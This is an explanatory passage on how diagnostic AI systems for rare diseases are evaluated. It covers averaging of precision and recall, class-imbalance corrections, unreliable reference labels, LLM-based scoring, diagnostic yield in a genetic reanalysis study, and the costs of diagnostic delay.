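When a paper doesn't state how it averaged, comparing its precision, recall and accuracy can help. *A Multi-Granularity Concept Sparse Activation and Hierarchical Knowledge Graph Fusion Framework* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a system on 100 questions about rare diseases. With one of two language models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the system had a precision of 0.74, a recall of 0.71 and an accuracy of 0.83. These can't be micro averages with one answer per question, since all three would then be equal. They could be macro averages, or the system may have named several diseases for some questions and none for others, or "accuracy"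 may refer to something else. The size of the improvement over the language model alone also depends on the metric, with accuracy rising by 22 percentage points but recall by only 10.

### How the mix of patients changes each average

Suppose another clinic has 1,000 patients with each of the three diseases, and the system makes the same kinds of error at the same rates. Macro recall is still 71.5%, but accuracy falls to 71.5%, because the two are identical when every disease has the same number of patients. Precision for A drops from 97% to 58% because the system now mislabels many more patients with B and C as A. Precision for C rises from 50% to 94%.

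*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) uses the "balanced error", which is 1 − macro recall, because it does not depend on how common each class is. This makes it useful for comparing systems tested on different groups of patients. But a clinic that wants to know what share of its own patients will get the right diagnosis needs accuracy, measured on a similar mix of patients. Macro precision is harder to interpret because it gives every disease equal weight but still changes with the mix of patients.

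### Why systems favour common diseases

Suppose 50,000 people have disease D and 100 have disease E, so D is 500 times more common. A particular set of findings occurs in 1% of people with D and 80% of people with E, which makes it 80 times as likely in E as in D. Yet 500 people with D have these findings, compared with 80 people with E, so a doctor who diagnoses D will be right 86% of the time. By Bayes' rule, E becomes the more probable diagnosis only when the findings are more than 500 times as likely in E as in D.

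A system that names the most probable disease is therefore behaving correctly if the aim is to be right as often as possible, but it will miss every patient with E whose findings are less distinctive than that. Its recall for a rare disease can be zero even when its probabilities are correct.

Training can add real errors to this. Menon and colleagues note that a model has few examples from which to learn a rare class, so what it learns may not hold for new cases. They also note that, in the usual training method, each example of a common class pushes down the scores of all other classes, and a rare class has few examples of its own to push its score back up.

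These problems mainly concern classifiers trained on labelled patients, such as the one Zhao and colleagues built to separate rare from common diseases. DeepRare relies on general language models, which its developers did not train on diagnosed patients. Its instructions to name only rare diseases are a very crude correction for frequency, because they remove all common diseases from the label set.

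### Resampling and class weights

One remedy is to rebalance the training data. Random undersampling discards cases from the larger group until the groups are the same size. With 100 patients and 9,900 healthy people, it would discard 9,800 of the healthy people. Random oversampling duplicates cases from the smaller group instead. SMOTE, a common variant of oversampling, creates artificial patients by interpolating between similar real ones.

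van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three methods on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumours, 20% of them malignant. They trained models on four fifths of the women and tested them on the rest.

| | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, threshold 50% | 29–31% | 96% |
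| Rebalanced data at 50%, or original data at 19.2% | 69–75% | 74–78% |

Rebalancing the training data more than doubled recall, but so did lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in that data, without rebalancing. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout, so rebalancing had not improved the models' ability to distinguish malignant tumours from the rest. These figures imply that precision fell from about two thirds to between 41% and 47% as recall rose.

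Rebalancing did change the predicted probabilities. Making two groups equal in size multiplies the odds of disease that a model learns by the original ratio of non-cases to cases. This training set had 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one, so a tumour with a true risk of 10% should get a predicted risk of about 32%. The predicted odds were 3.7 to 4.5 times too high on average, close to the expected 4.2. At risk thresholds of 30% or more, using the rebalanced models to decide which women to treat would have been worse than treating nobody, by van den Goorbergh and colleagues' measure of benefit.

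By the same arithmetic, full rebalancing for a rare disease that affects 1 in 2,000 people would multiply the odds by 1,999. A person with a true risk of 1% would then appear to have a risk of 95%.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with several types of model on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. None of the three methods systematically improved AUROC, and the average changes were between −0.01 and −0.002. The predicted probabilities generally became less accurate. In a dataset where 4% of people had undiagnosed type 2 diabetes, oversampling left one model's AUROC at 0.83 but made its predicted odds about 26 times too high, close to the calculated factor of 24.

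The one exception was low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.19 and made the probabilities much less accurate.

A developer who knows how the data were rebalanced can undo most of the distortion by dividing the odds by the same ratio. But Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues, published in 2025, in which standard corrections did not fully repair the probabilities.

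The evidence against rebalancing is strong for moderately uncommon outcomes, but the rarest outcome in Andersen and colleagues' study had a prevalence of 1.9%. They warn that their results may not apply to very small, highly imbalanced datasets, which is what most rare diseases would provide. They also tested only full rebalancing and yes-or-no outcomes. There is no mathematical reason to expect rebalancing to distort the probabilities less for a rarer disease, but it might still help a model rank patients for that disease.

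**Class weights** make errors on rare diseases count for more during training without changing the data. Giving a patient a weight of 99 has the same effect on the training objective as including 99 copies of that patient. Weights should therefore raise recall, lower precision and inflate probabilities just as oversampling does, although Menon and colleagues point out that they may have almost no effect on a model flexible enough to fit all its training examples perfectly, because they then multiply errors that are already zero.

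### Logit adjustment and moving the threshold

A classifier usually calculates a score for each disease, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Logit adjustment lowers the scores of common diseases before the system picks the highest:

Adjusted score = score − τ × log(frequency of the disease in the training data)

The number τ sets the strength of the correction. At τ = 1, the adjustment amounts to dividing each disease's probability by its frequency, so the system names whichever disease would make the patient's findings most likely, however rare it is. Menon and colleagues show that no other rule can achieve a higher macro recall if the original probabilities are correct.

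Disease E illustrates the downside of this. Suppose the system diagnoses all 50,100 people with D or E, and the findings described earlier are the only evidence for E.

| | Most probable disease | After logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| People with E whom the system finds | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| People with D whom it calls E | 0 | 500 |
| Precision for E | Undefined | 14% |
| Macro recall | 50% | 89.5% |
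| Accuracy | 99.8% | 99.0% |

Macro recall improves greatly, but the number of wrong diagnoses rises from 100 to 520. That might be worthwhile if E is treatable and a quick blood test can rule it out, but terrible if the next step is surgery. Logit adjustment doesn't account for this difference. It allows up to 500 false positives for each patient found, based only on E being 500 times rarer. Van Calster and colleagues make the general point that class imbalance should not be confused with how harmful errors are or with medical importance.

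Menon and colleagues tested the method on photographs rather than patient data. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures, adjusting the scores after training raised macro recall from 61% to 66%. Building the adjustment into training gave about the same result.

Correcting for class frequency twice can lower overall accuracy. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), researchers trained models on an image collection whose most common class had 100 times as many examples as its rarest. Adding a second correction, logit adjustment, to balanced resampling raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 18.2% to 31.4%. But accuracy on the most common classes fell from 64.3% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 45.8% to 45.0%.

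A more useful version for a clinic replaces the training frequencies with the clinic's own instead of treating all diseases as equally common. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes this generalisation, in which the developer subtracts the log of each disease's training frequency and adds the log of its frequency in the target population. If D is only 20 times more common than E in a referral clinic, the same findings make E four times as probable as D, and the system should report this. The method requires probabilities that match observed frequencies in the training population, so a developer who has distorted them by resampling must also correct for that.

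With only one disease to detect, the simplest remedy is to move the decision threshold. Lowering it raises recall and usually lowers precision, as in the ovarian tumour data, but doesn't alter the predicted probabilities, so a clinic can change the threshold later without retraining the model. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues and Andersen and colleagues both prefer this to resampling. However, the 19.2% threshold was chosen to match prevalence and has no separate medical justification.

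### Seven thousand detectors

Some systems test for each disease separately instead of choosing among them. Suppose a system has 7,000 detectors, one for each disease, and each has a specificity of 99.99%. Each detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 people without its disease, so a person with none of the diseases receives 7,000 × 0.0001 = 0.7 false flags on average. If the detectors' errors are independent, the chance that this person gets no false flags is 0.9999^7,000, or just under 50%, so about half of unaffected people would get at least one.

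Among 10,000 people, that makes about 7,000 false flags. If 5% of these people had a rare disease and the detectors found them all, there would be 500 true flags, and overall precision would be about 7%. To keep false flags to one per 100 people, each detector would need a specificity of about 99.99986%.

Real detectors would not be independent, because many rare diseases resemble one another. The average would still be 0.7 false flags per person, but the flags would fall on fewer people. If every wrongly flagged person received ten flags, only 7% of people would be affected. A clinic could handle this more easily, since one review could deal with all ten.

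Most of the false flags would come from diseases that almost nobody has. In a million people, a detector for a disease that affects 1 in 2,000, the European upper limit for a rare disease, could find 500 patients while raising 100 false flags. A detector for a disease that affects one person in a million would also raise 100 false flags but find only one patient.

A developer could therefore remove most of the false flags by dropping most of the diseases. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues found that 149 diseases account for roughly four fifths of patients. Detectors for those alone would raise only about 150 false flags among 10,000 people, and if they found every patient with those diseases, they would also raise about 400 true flags. Precision would be about 73% and micro recall 80%. Macro recall over all 7,000 diseases would be 2%, because the system could never find anyone with the other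 6,851. The developer's choice of measure matters to patients with the rarest diseases, because micro recall would be high even though the system missed all of them.

### One test case per disease

Macro averages require a score for each disease, but test sets rarely contain enough patients with each disease to estimate that score reliably. If a system correctly diagnoses 4 of 10 patients, as with disease C, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 17% to 69%. If a disease has only one patient and the system diagnoses that patient correctly, its measured recall is 100%, with an interval from about 21% to 100%.

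DeepRare's largest test set, DDD, has 2,283 cases covering 2,150 diseases, so DeepRare's recall@1 of 43% on that set is close to a macro average. Zhao and colleagues took the cases from Gene2Phenotype, a database that links genes to diseases and their signs. This may explain why there is about one case per disease, and some cases may be closer to summaries of a disease than to individual patients.

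DeepRare's results on this set are less impressive than its overall average. DeepSeek-V3, the language model it runs on, had a recall@1 of 34% by itself. That is nine points below DeepRare, the smallest gap between the two on any of the eight sets. PhenoBrain, a diagnostic program that works from HPO terms, reached 39%, and its recall@5 was higher than DeepRare's, at 63% compared with 57%.

Zhao and colleagues also report results by the number of test cases per disease. For diseases with more than ten cases, DeepRare had consistently higher recall than the other systems. Among diseases with ten or fewer, DeepRare's recall@1 was above 80% for 31.8% of diseases, compared with 26.6% for DeepSeek-R1, 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.5% for Baichuan-M1, a smaller medical model.

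With five cases or fewer, DeepRare can score above 80% on a disease only by getting every case right, and with a single case, one lucky answer is enough. Its scores therefore don't show that it is reliable for nearly a third of these diseases. The table gives the chance of scoring above 80% when the system's true recall for a disease is 43% and when it is 90%.

| Test cases | True recall 43% | True recall 90% |
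|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 90% |
| 2 | 18% | 81% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 74% |

The sizes of the test sets, and the small overlap between their diseases, imply that at least 57% of the 3,134 diseases had exactly one case. If DeepRare's true recall were 43% for each of these diseases, 43% of them would be above the line by chance. They would account for about 25 of the 31.8 percentage points, even though DeepRare would not be reliable for any of them.

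The comparison between systems is more reliable, because they were tested on the same cases, covering thousands of diseases. Chance errors on individual diseases largely cancel out in an average. On DDD, the 95% confidence interval for DeepRare's recall@1 is only about 41% to 45%. Researchers can therefore estimate quite precisely how often the system is right across rare diseases without knowing which ones it recognises.

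More data would help, but only up to a point. Measuring recall for one disease to within ten percentage points takes about 100 patients. About 85% of rare diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, so finding 100 patients with one of them would mean finding every patient in a population of more than 100 million.

Grouping similar diseases is more practical. Zhao and colleagues sorted the cases by body system and found a recall@1 of 66% for kidney and urinary diseases but 31% for respiratory diseases. A lung specialist who knows these figures can be more careful with the system's suggestions, although recall for any particular lung disease could still be far above or below 31%.

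## What counts as a correct or a false diagnosis

DeepRare's recall of 31% for respiratory diseases means that its first answer matched the reference diagnosis in 31% of cases. The reference diagnosis is the one researchers treat as correct when they score a system. It may come from a diagnostic code, a published case report, a genetic test or a doctor who has reread the patient's chart. Any of these can be wrong or incomplete, which changes the system's score even if its answers stay the same.

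### Undiagnosed patients among the controls

Researchers usually treat anyone without a recorded diagnosis as a control, meaning a person without the disease. Suppose only 50 of the 100 patients in the example population of 10,000 have a recorded diagnosis, and the system flags 39 of them. It also flags 39 of the 50 undiagnosed patients and 644 healthy people. All 683 count as false positives. Measured precision is then 39 / 722, or 5.4%, which is half the true figure of 10.8%. Specificity barely changes, from 93.5% to 93.1%. Measured recall stays at 78%, though a real system would probably recognise fewer of the undiagnosed patients.

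If a system finds diagnosed and undiagnosed patients equally well, its measured precision is its true precision multiplied by the share of patients with the disease who have been diagnosed. Measured precision especially understates the performance of case-finding tools, because every undiagnosed patient they find counts as a false positive.

One remedy is to look more closely at the patients a system flags. UCLA researchers did this in 2024 with PheNet, a tool for finding people with common variable immunodeficiency (CVID). PheNet learned how CVID tends to appear in health records from confirmed patients' records and the medical literature, then ranked other patients by how closely they matched. According to UCLA Health's *Machine learning tool identifies rare, undiagnosed immune disorders*, blinded reviewers read the charts of the 100 highest-ranked patients and judged that 74% probably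 had CVID. A study that relied on codes would have counted any of them without a recorded diagnosis as a false positive.

The 74% precision applies only to the top 100 names in a database of millions of records. Precision would presumably be lower further down the list, and the review did not measure recall. The reviewers judged only that these patients "probably" had CVID, since no genetic test can settle the diagnosis. UCLA Health puts the prevalence of CVID at 1 in 25,000, so one would expect 74 patients among 1.85 million people. Finding that many in the top 100 suggests that the hospital attracts such patients, that CVID is more common than estimated, or that the reviewers were too lenient.

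MendelScan's algorithm for CVID had a precision of only 9–10%, but that figure covers every flag in general practice and counts only coded diagnoses as correct, so it doesn't show that PheNet is the better tool.

The UCLA team then tested PheNet on more than 6 million records from the University of California and Vanderbilt. Immunology clinics at four other University of California campuses joined a project in which specialists see the patients PheNet identifies. The number of diagnoses those specialists confirm would be better evidence than a chart review, but UCLA Health's account does not give that number.

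### Estimating how many patients are undiagnosed

Jordan, Vy and Do (2023), in *A deep learning transformer model predicts high rates of undiagnosed rare disease*, tried to count undiagnosed patients without examining anyone. Their model, RarePT, predicts whether a person has a particular diagnosis from their other diagnostic codes, age and sex. They trained it on part of UK Biobank, a research collection of volunteers' health data, then used it to check all 436,407 participants for 155 diagnoses, each recorded in fewer than 1 in 2,000 of them.

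RarePT flagged 41% of participants for at least one of these diagnoses, although only 5% had one on record. The median number of flags per diagnosis was 2,135. No diagnosis had more than about 218 recorded cases, so one with 2,135 flags could have a measured precision of at most about 10%.

Some apparent false positives may be undiagnosed patients, but many are probably errors. Jordan and colleagues trained RarePT on equal numbers of cases and controls for each diagnosis and flagged anyone with a score of 0.95 or more. As in the earlier example of full rebalancing, a score of 0.95 can correspond to a real risk of only about 1%. Most flags near the threshold would then be wrong even if every record were complete.

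Laboratory tests provide independent evidence that some of the flags are right. UK Biobank tested its volunteers when they joined and generally did not send the results to them or their doctors. RarePT did not use the results. Jordan and colleagues matched 32 of the diagnoses with relevant tests, which gave 75 diagnosis-test pairs. Among people without the diagnosis on record, those RarePT had flagged were significantly more likely to have an abnormal result in 47 of the 75 pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs at random 100 times, no shuffle produced as many strong associations, so poor general health is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the median increase in the odds of an abnormal result was only 57%, which would be compatible with most of the flags being wrong.

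To estimate the number of undiagnosed patients, Jordan and colleagues identified "confirmed controls", people whose result on the relevant test was close to average. They measured how often RarePT flagged these people and assumed that it would wrongly flag the other controls at the same rate. They counted any flagged controls beyond the number expected at that rate as undiagnosed patients.

For example, suppose RarePT flags 0.5% of confirmed controls and 40% of diagnosed patients. Among 100,000 other controls, a 0.5% rate would produce 500 false positives. If RarePT flags 620, the 120 extra flags imply about 300 undiagnosed patients, because RarePT would flag only 40% of them.

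By this method, the median proportion of undiagnosed patients across diseases was 83%. If that is right, and RarePT is as good at recognising undiagnosed patients as diagnosed ones, its true precision would be about six times its measured precision.

However, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed false positive rate. The other controls include everyone with an unusual test result, so they may be less healthy than the confirmed controls and produce more false positives. If their true rate in the example were 0.6%, 600 of the 620 flags would be false, and the estimate would fall from about 300 undiagnosed patients to about 50. Jordan and colleagues also warn that their automated process may have overlooked some existing diagnoses. They add that UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than average and less likely to seek a diagnosis, so the undiagnosed rate may be lower in the general population.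 The study is good evidence that undiagnosed patients are common, but the 83% figure is very uncertain.

### Codes that are wrong or too broad

Records can also contain the opposite error, a diagnosis for someone who doesn't have the disease. Greco, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Weakly Supervised Transformer to Support Rare Disease Diagnosis* that a diagnosis code may have been entered for billing or because a doctor wanted to rule the disease out, or may remain from an outdated assessment. Correctly leaving such a person unflagged then counts as a missed case and lowers a system's measured recall, while flagging them counts as a true positive and raises its measured precision.

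MendelScan's test on fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva (FOP), a disease in which muscle and other soft tissue gradually turn to bone, is an extreme example. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues found 229 patients with the diagnostic code, but published prevalence figures suggest that fewer than 20 of them had FOP. The code also covers other types of progressive myositis ossificans, in which bone forms in muscle.

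The algorithm flagged none of the 229, so its measured recall and precision were both zero. Because no more than 20 of them truly had FOP, even an algorithm that flagged all the true patients and no one else would have had a measured recall below 9%. With so few true patients, finding none is still compatible with a true recall of about 15%. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues still think the algorithm is worth trying in practice, because early diagnosis of FOP is crucial for the patient's outlook.

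When a diagnosis code is too broad, the published prevalence of the disease can give a worse estimate of precision than the prevalence of the code, even though the published figure is closer to the truth. Suppose a better algorithm flagged 10 of 20 true FOP patients and none of the other 209 people with the code. Its true recall would be 50%, but its measured recall would be 10 / 229, or 4.4%. Precision calculated from the prevalence of the code would still be correct, because the recall is too low and the prevalence too high by the same factor. Precision calculated from the published prevalence would be much too low, because only the recall would be wrong.

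### How WEST learns from unreliable labels

A developer who needs thousands of training cases for a rare disease may have to use unreliable records. In these cases, a label states whether the patient has the disease. WEST, the system that Greco and colleagues built, combines a few reliable labels with many unreliable ones. *WEST AI Algorithm May Help Speed Diagnosis of Rare Diseases* (2026), an article from NCATS, the part of the US National Institutes of Health that supported the work, quotes Tianxi Cai, one of the developers, as saying "we pretend these data are labeled and use them to guide us".

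Greco and colleagues tested the method on pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs), using records from Boston Children's Hospital. They started with patients who had a code suggesting the disease. Of these, 531 had "gold" labels, which recorded whether they had the disease based on an expert's chart review or a disease registry. For the other 13,774, an older program used their codes to estimate the probability of disease. The researchers used the gold patients to adjust these probabilities, called "silver" labels.

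WEST then trains on both groups. The gold patients appear several times in the training data so that the much larger silver group doesn't outweigh them. After each round of training, WEST replaces every silver patient's label with a new probability estimate but leaves the gold labels unchanged.

This can work if the errors in the silver labels are fairly random, because the model will then mostly learn the patterns shared by patients who really have the disease. Systematic errors are more dangerous because WEST could learn them. If the initial labels consistently record severe asthma as pulmonary hypertension, WEST could repeat that mistake in the next set of labels, and only the data from the gold patients would counteract it.

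Greco and colleagues kept 106 gold patients out of training for model selection and testing. With the threshold set for a recall of 85%, WEST had a precision of 87.6%. At the same recall, counting the relevant codes in a patient's record gave a precision of 65.1%, and XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method trained on the same features, gave 85.5%. With so few patients, the gap between WEST and XGBoost is only about two false positives. WEST had a clearer lead in AUROC, at 0.91 compared with 0.82.

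The high precision also depends on how common the disease was in the test group. Greco and colleagues later divided 69 patients with the disease into subgroups, so about 65% of the test group probably had it. If so, WEST's specificity was about 78%, and its precision would fall to about 17% in a group where 5% of patients had the disease.

Using gold labels for the test was still the right choice, because a model tested against the silver labels could have scored well by reproducing their errors. But gold labels are also biased. A registry requires a confirmed diagnosis, so it leaves out patients with unusual symptoms whom doctors have missed. Recall measured on registry patients is probably higher than it would be for other patients.

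### Answers that are nearly right

Even when the reference diagnosis is correct, someone has to decide whether a system's answer matches it. "Riley-Day syndrome" and "hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathy, type III" are two names for the same disease. If the reference diagnosis is geleophysic dysplasia 2, the answer "geleophysic dysplasia" is correct but less specific, because it names the group that includes that disease. A rule that accepts only the exact name would mark both answers wrong, which lowers recall. For a ranked list of fixed length, precision falls in the same proportion.

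Reese and colleagues found 36 earlier studies of language models and diagnosis. In 34 of them, people, usually doctors, compared the model's answers with the true diagnosis. Scorers often disagree. For example, in one study of 80 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, two scorers agreed on only 66% of scores. Reese and colleagues describe a patient with a *Staphylococcus aureus* infection of the blood and of a vascular graft. GPT-4's fourth suggestion was an infection of the aortic valve, which is similar but names the wrong site and no bacterium. One scorer might reasonably give partial credit and another none.

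To avoid such judgements, Reese and colleagues used Mondo, a catalogue that links the names of diseases and arranges them from general to specific. Software looked for a Mondo name or synonym that exactly matched each answer. If it found none, it chose the closest entry, provided it was similar enough. An answer counted as correct if it was the reference diagnosis, an equivalent entry, or a slightly broader disease that included it. Accepting broader diseases was fair because the systems received no genetic data and often couldn't have distinguished genetic subtypes.

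The software found a Mondo entry for about 95% of the answers, but that figure includes any wrong matches. Correct answers among the remaining 5% would have counted as wrong, making recall slightly too low, while wrong matches could have raised or lowered recall. A fixed matching rule still gives the same answer the same score every time.

Zhao and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-4o, to score DeepRare and its competitors. GPT-4o received the five predicted diseases and the reference diagnosis, and had to reply with the rank of the correct prediction or "No". The instructions had no rule for synonyms, subtypes or broader diseases, so it was left to GPT-4o whether these counted as correct. Zhao and colleagues say they checked the reliability of GPT-4o's scoring and refer readers to a supplement for the details. They also had ten specialists examine the references that DeepRare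 cited in 180 cases, which tested DeepRare's evidence rather than GPT-4o's scoring. On average, 95.4% of the references were accurate.

Because the same judge scored every system, a lenient or strict judge would probably affect their scores more than their ranking. The ranking could still be unfair if one system tended to give broader answers than another.

Zhao and colleagues' review of DeepRare's failures shows how much the matching rule can affect recall. Three specialists examined 200 cases in which the correct diagnosis was missing from DeepRare's top five. In 38.5% of them, DeepRare had found the right clinical category but named a disease that looks much the same, such as Cornelia de Lange syndrome instead of CTCF-related disorder. In another 15.5%, it had named a different but medically related disease. If a very generous rule counted all of these as correct, recall@5 would rise from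 about 58% to about 81%, counting each patient equally.

Whether such a rule would be reasonable depends on what the doctor does next. Naming a lookalike disease may do little harm if the doctor is going to sequence all the patient's genes anyway, but it could matter a great deal if the doctor orders a test for just one gene or starts a treatment. Requiring the correct gene instead of the disease is much stricter. Reese and colleagues cite a study of 276 published cases in which GPT-4 put the correct gene in its top ten only 12–14% of the time. A patient with Bardet-Biedl syndrome, for instance, may have a harmful variant in any of at least 22 genes, so a model can recognise the syndrome and still name the wrong gene.

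### From a lead to a diagnosis at Boston Children's Hospital

Systems that reanalyze old genetic tests produce leads, which count as diagnoses only after people have checked them. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes one such study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI gave the model o3 Deep Research 376 cases that earlier analyses had left unsolved. Its leads resulted in 18 confirmed diagnoses, or 4.8% of cases.

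For each case, the model received the patient's HPO terms, age and sex, a table of genetic variants that might be relevant, and sometimes a doctor's notes. For most patients, the data also covered both parents. The model had to propose the most plausible genetic explanation and give the evidence for it.

At least two researchers then reviewed each candidate, using the same framework that clinical laboratories use to classify variants. To count as a diagnosis, the variant had to be "pathogenic" or "likely pathogenic", which conventionally means at least 90% certainty. A certified clinical laboratory then had to confirm the finding, and the clinical team had to return the result to the family. In one case, the model flagged a possible missing piece of chromosome 22 that was not in the table, partly because the data from that region were poor. A new genome test confirmed it.

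The researchers had first refined the method on solved cases.

| Solved cases | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Various rare conditions | 48 of 51 | 94% |
| Neuromuscular diseases | 45 of 57 | 79% |
| Long-read genome tests | 15 of 15 | 100% |

In the first two groups, a case counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer in both runs. In the third, the model named the right gene every time but found both disease-causing variants in only 12 cases. These results probably overstate the model's performance somewhat, because the researchers used the solved cases to improve their instructions to the model, and because existing methods could already solve those cases.

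The reference diagnoses were not perfect either. Catherine Brownstein, one of the Boston researchers, told Spichak that the model had seemed to get one of 20 solved cases wrong, but her team looked again and found that it had identified a second diagnosis the clinicians had missed. Correcting the reference is sensible, but rechecking only the disagreements can bias the score upwards, because a mistake that the model and the clinicians share still counts as a correct answer.

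### Why 4.8% is a yield

The 4.8% is a diagnostic yield, the share of cases that end in a diagnosis. The denominator of precision is the number of leads the model proposed, so the same 18 diagnoses could come with very different levels of precision.

| Leads proposed | Yield | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.8% | 30% |
| 376, one per case | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 752, two per case | 4.8% | 2.4% |

The instructions asked for one cause per case, but the model sometimes named two genes, and in some of the solved cases it answered "unknown". The number of leads could therefore have been above or below 376. Some leads have also not yet been confirmed or ruled out. For example, the model linked a variant in the gene S1PR1 to one patient's vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment, and the researchers are still investigating whether it is the cause. Counting every unconfirmed lead as false may underestimate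 precision.

The yield also differs from recall, which is the share of patients with a discoverable genetic cause for whom the model found it. Recall can't be calculated here because nobody knows how many of the 376 patients have such a cause. That number probably differs greatly between the groups in the study. The yield was 10% for 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions but 1% for 200 sudden unexpected deaths in children. Without those 200 cases, the overall yield would have been 9.1%. The highest yield, 13.3% for early psychosis, comes from two diagnoses among 15 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 38%.

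People outside the research team had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but these were missing from the records the team reviewed. The seven are useful for testing the model because other people had reached the same answer independently, but they add much less benefit for patients. The yield of diagnoses that were new to everyone was 11 in 376, or 2.9%.

The study had no comparison group, so it's hard to tell how much of the yield came from the model and how much from re-examining the cases. OpenAI says that similar reanalysis studies also find diagnoses in less than 10% of heavily reviewed cases. In several of the Boston cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so a cheaper automatic search might have found it. The study did not test OpenAI's newer models.

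The researchers did not measure the work caused by false leads or the time and money spent reviewing them. If the model had proposed one lead per case and two people had each spent half an hour reviewing each lead, the reviews would have taken 376 hours, or about 21 hours per confirmed diagnosis and 34 per new one. That might be a very good use of specialists' time after years of fruitless investigation. But the half hour is an assumption, and a lead that requires another genome test would take far longer.

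## What a missed diagnosis and a false diagnosis cost

To judge whether the Boston researchers' 18 diagnoses were worth the work of checking false leads, a clinician would need to know what happens to patients whose disease is missed and to people told they may have a disease they don't have.

The harm a false positive does depends on how far it gets. A false flag leads to a test, or just to a second look at the records. A false diagnosis is a wrong conclusion that a doctor has accepted, and it leads to treatment. MendelScan's false positives were all false flags, and each could become a false diagnosis only if the review and the follow-up tests also went wrong. (A later section covers how clinicians respond to a system's wrong suggestions.)

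The harm from a missed diagnosis depends on what would have happened without the system. If a case-finding tool fails to flag a patient, the patient is no worse off than without the tool, unless the lack of a flag reassures a doctor who would have kept looking. The patient does lose the time the tool could have saved, such as the median of 11 months for MendelScan's early flags in common variable immunodeficiency.

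### How long diagnosis takes

*Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) analysed an online survey that EURORDIS, a European alliance of patient organisations, ran from March to June 2022 through its Rare Barometer programme. The analysis covered 6,507 people with nearly 1,700 different rare diseases in 41 European countries. Relatives, mostly parents, answered for about a third of the patients.

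On average, 4.7 years passed between the first symptoms and a confirmed diagnosis. The median was only about nine months, but a quarter of patients waited five years or more. A minority with very long searches raised the average, so it is a poor guide to the typical patient's wait. About 90% of the average delay came after the first contact with a health professional.

In the survey, 73% of respondents reported at least one misdiagnosis. This included cases where doctors neglected the symptoms, did not take them seriously or considered them psychological, so the share diagnosed with the wrong disease must be lower. Among those who reported a misdiagnosis, 68% said it had delayed suitable care and 52% said it had led to inappropriate care. This group had waited 5.6 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for everyone else. Misdiagnosis probably explains some of that gap, but a longer search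 also gives doctors more chances to be wrong.

The respondents were volunteers recruited through a survey panel, patient organisations and social media, and some had to recall dates from more than 20 years earlier. People who had a difficult search for a diagnosis may have been keener to take part, but the analysis left out everyone who was still undiagnosed, some of whom will have waited longest of all. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region*, a study of 7,909 patients in southern Italy, found a somewhat shorter average delay of 3.4 years. Almost the same share waited more than a year, 46% compared with 48% in the survey.

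### What the delay costs

*The cost of the diagnostic odyssey of patients with suspected rare diseases* (Glaubitz, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) uses German insurance claims from 2014 to 2019 to study 1,243 patients who went to specialist centres with a suspected rare disease. Before those visits, the patients had cost their insurers an average of €26,999, compared with €3,561 over the same period for other insured people of the same age and sex in the same area. The patients had also had an average of 3.1 hospital stays, compared with 0.5 for the other group.

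Caring for these patients would have cost money even if doctors had known the cause of their illness, so the difference of about €23,500 can't be treated as the cost of a missed diagnosis. The centres found a rare disease in only 25% of the patients, and 71% still had no diagnosis at the end of the project. Many of these undiagnosed patients may not have had a condition that doctors could have identified earlier.

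A 2023 study of seven rare diseases by the EveryLife Foundation for Rare Diseases, an American advocacy group, estimated that delayed diagnosis led to $86,000 to $517,000 per patient in avoidable medical costs and lost work, according to the trade magazine CLP. The researchers took medical costs from insurance claims. To estimate lost work, they multiplied the value of the hours that patients and carers missed by the years of delay. The foundation chose diseases with an established path to diagnosis, so the figures may not apply to the thousands of other rare diseases.

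Even among the seven, delay did not always raise medical costs. In fragile X syndrome, an inherited form of intellectual disability whose underlying cause doctors cannot yet treat, these costs were similar for early and late diagnoses. But carers missed 21.5 days of work in the year of a late diagnosis, compared with 12.8 in the year of a timely one.

Evidence on health is harder to interpret. *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 324 patients in Galicia, Spain. Those who had waited more than five years for a diagnosis were less independent in daily tasks, but they were also older when diagnosed, which may explain some of the difference.

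### Spinal muscular atrophy, before and after symptoms

Surveys can't show what an earlier diagnosis would have achieved, because patients who are diagnosed quickly differ in many other ways from those diagnosed slowly. Trials in spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) provide much better evidence. Babies with SMA lack a working copy of the gene SMN1, and the nerve cells that control their muscles die. A backup gene, SMN2, makes a little of the same protein, so babies with more copies of it usually have a milder disease. Most babies with only two copies develop type 1, the severe infant form. Without treatment, babies with type 1 never sit unaided, and nearly all die or need permanent ventilation by the age of two.

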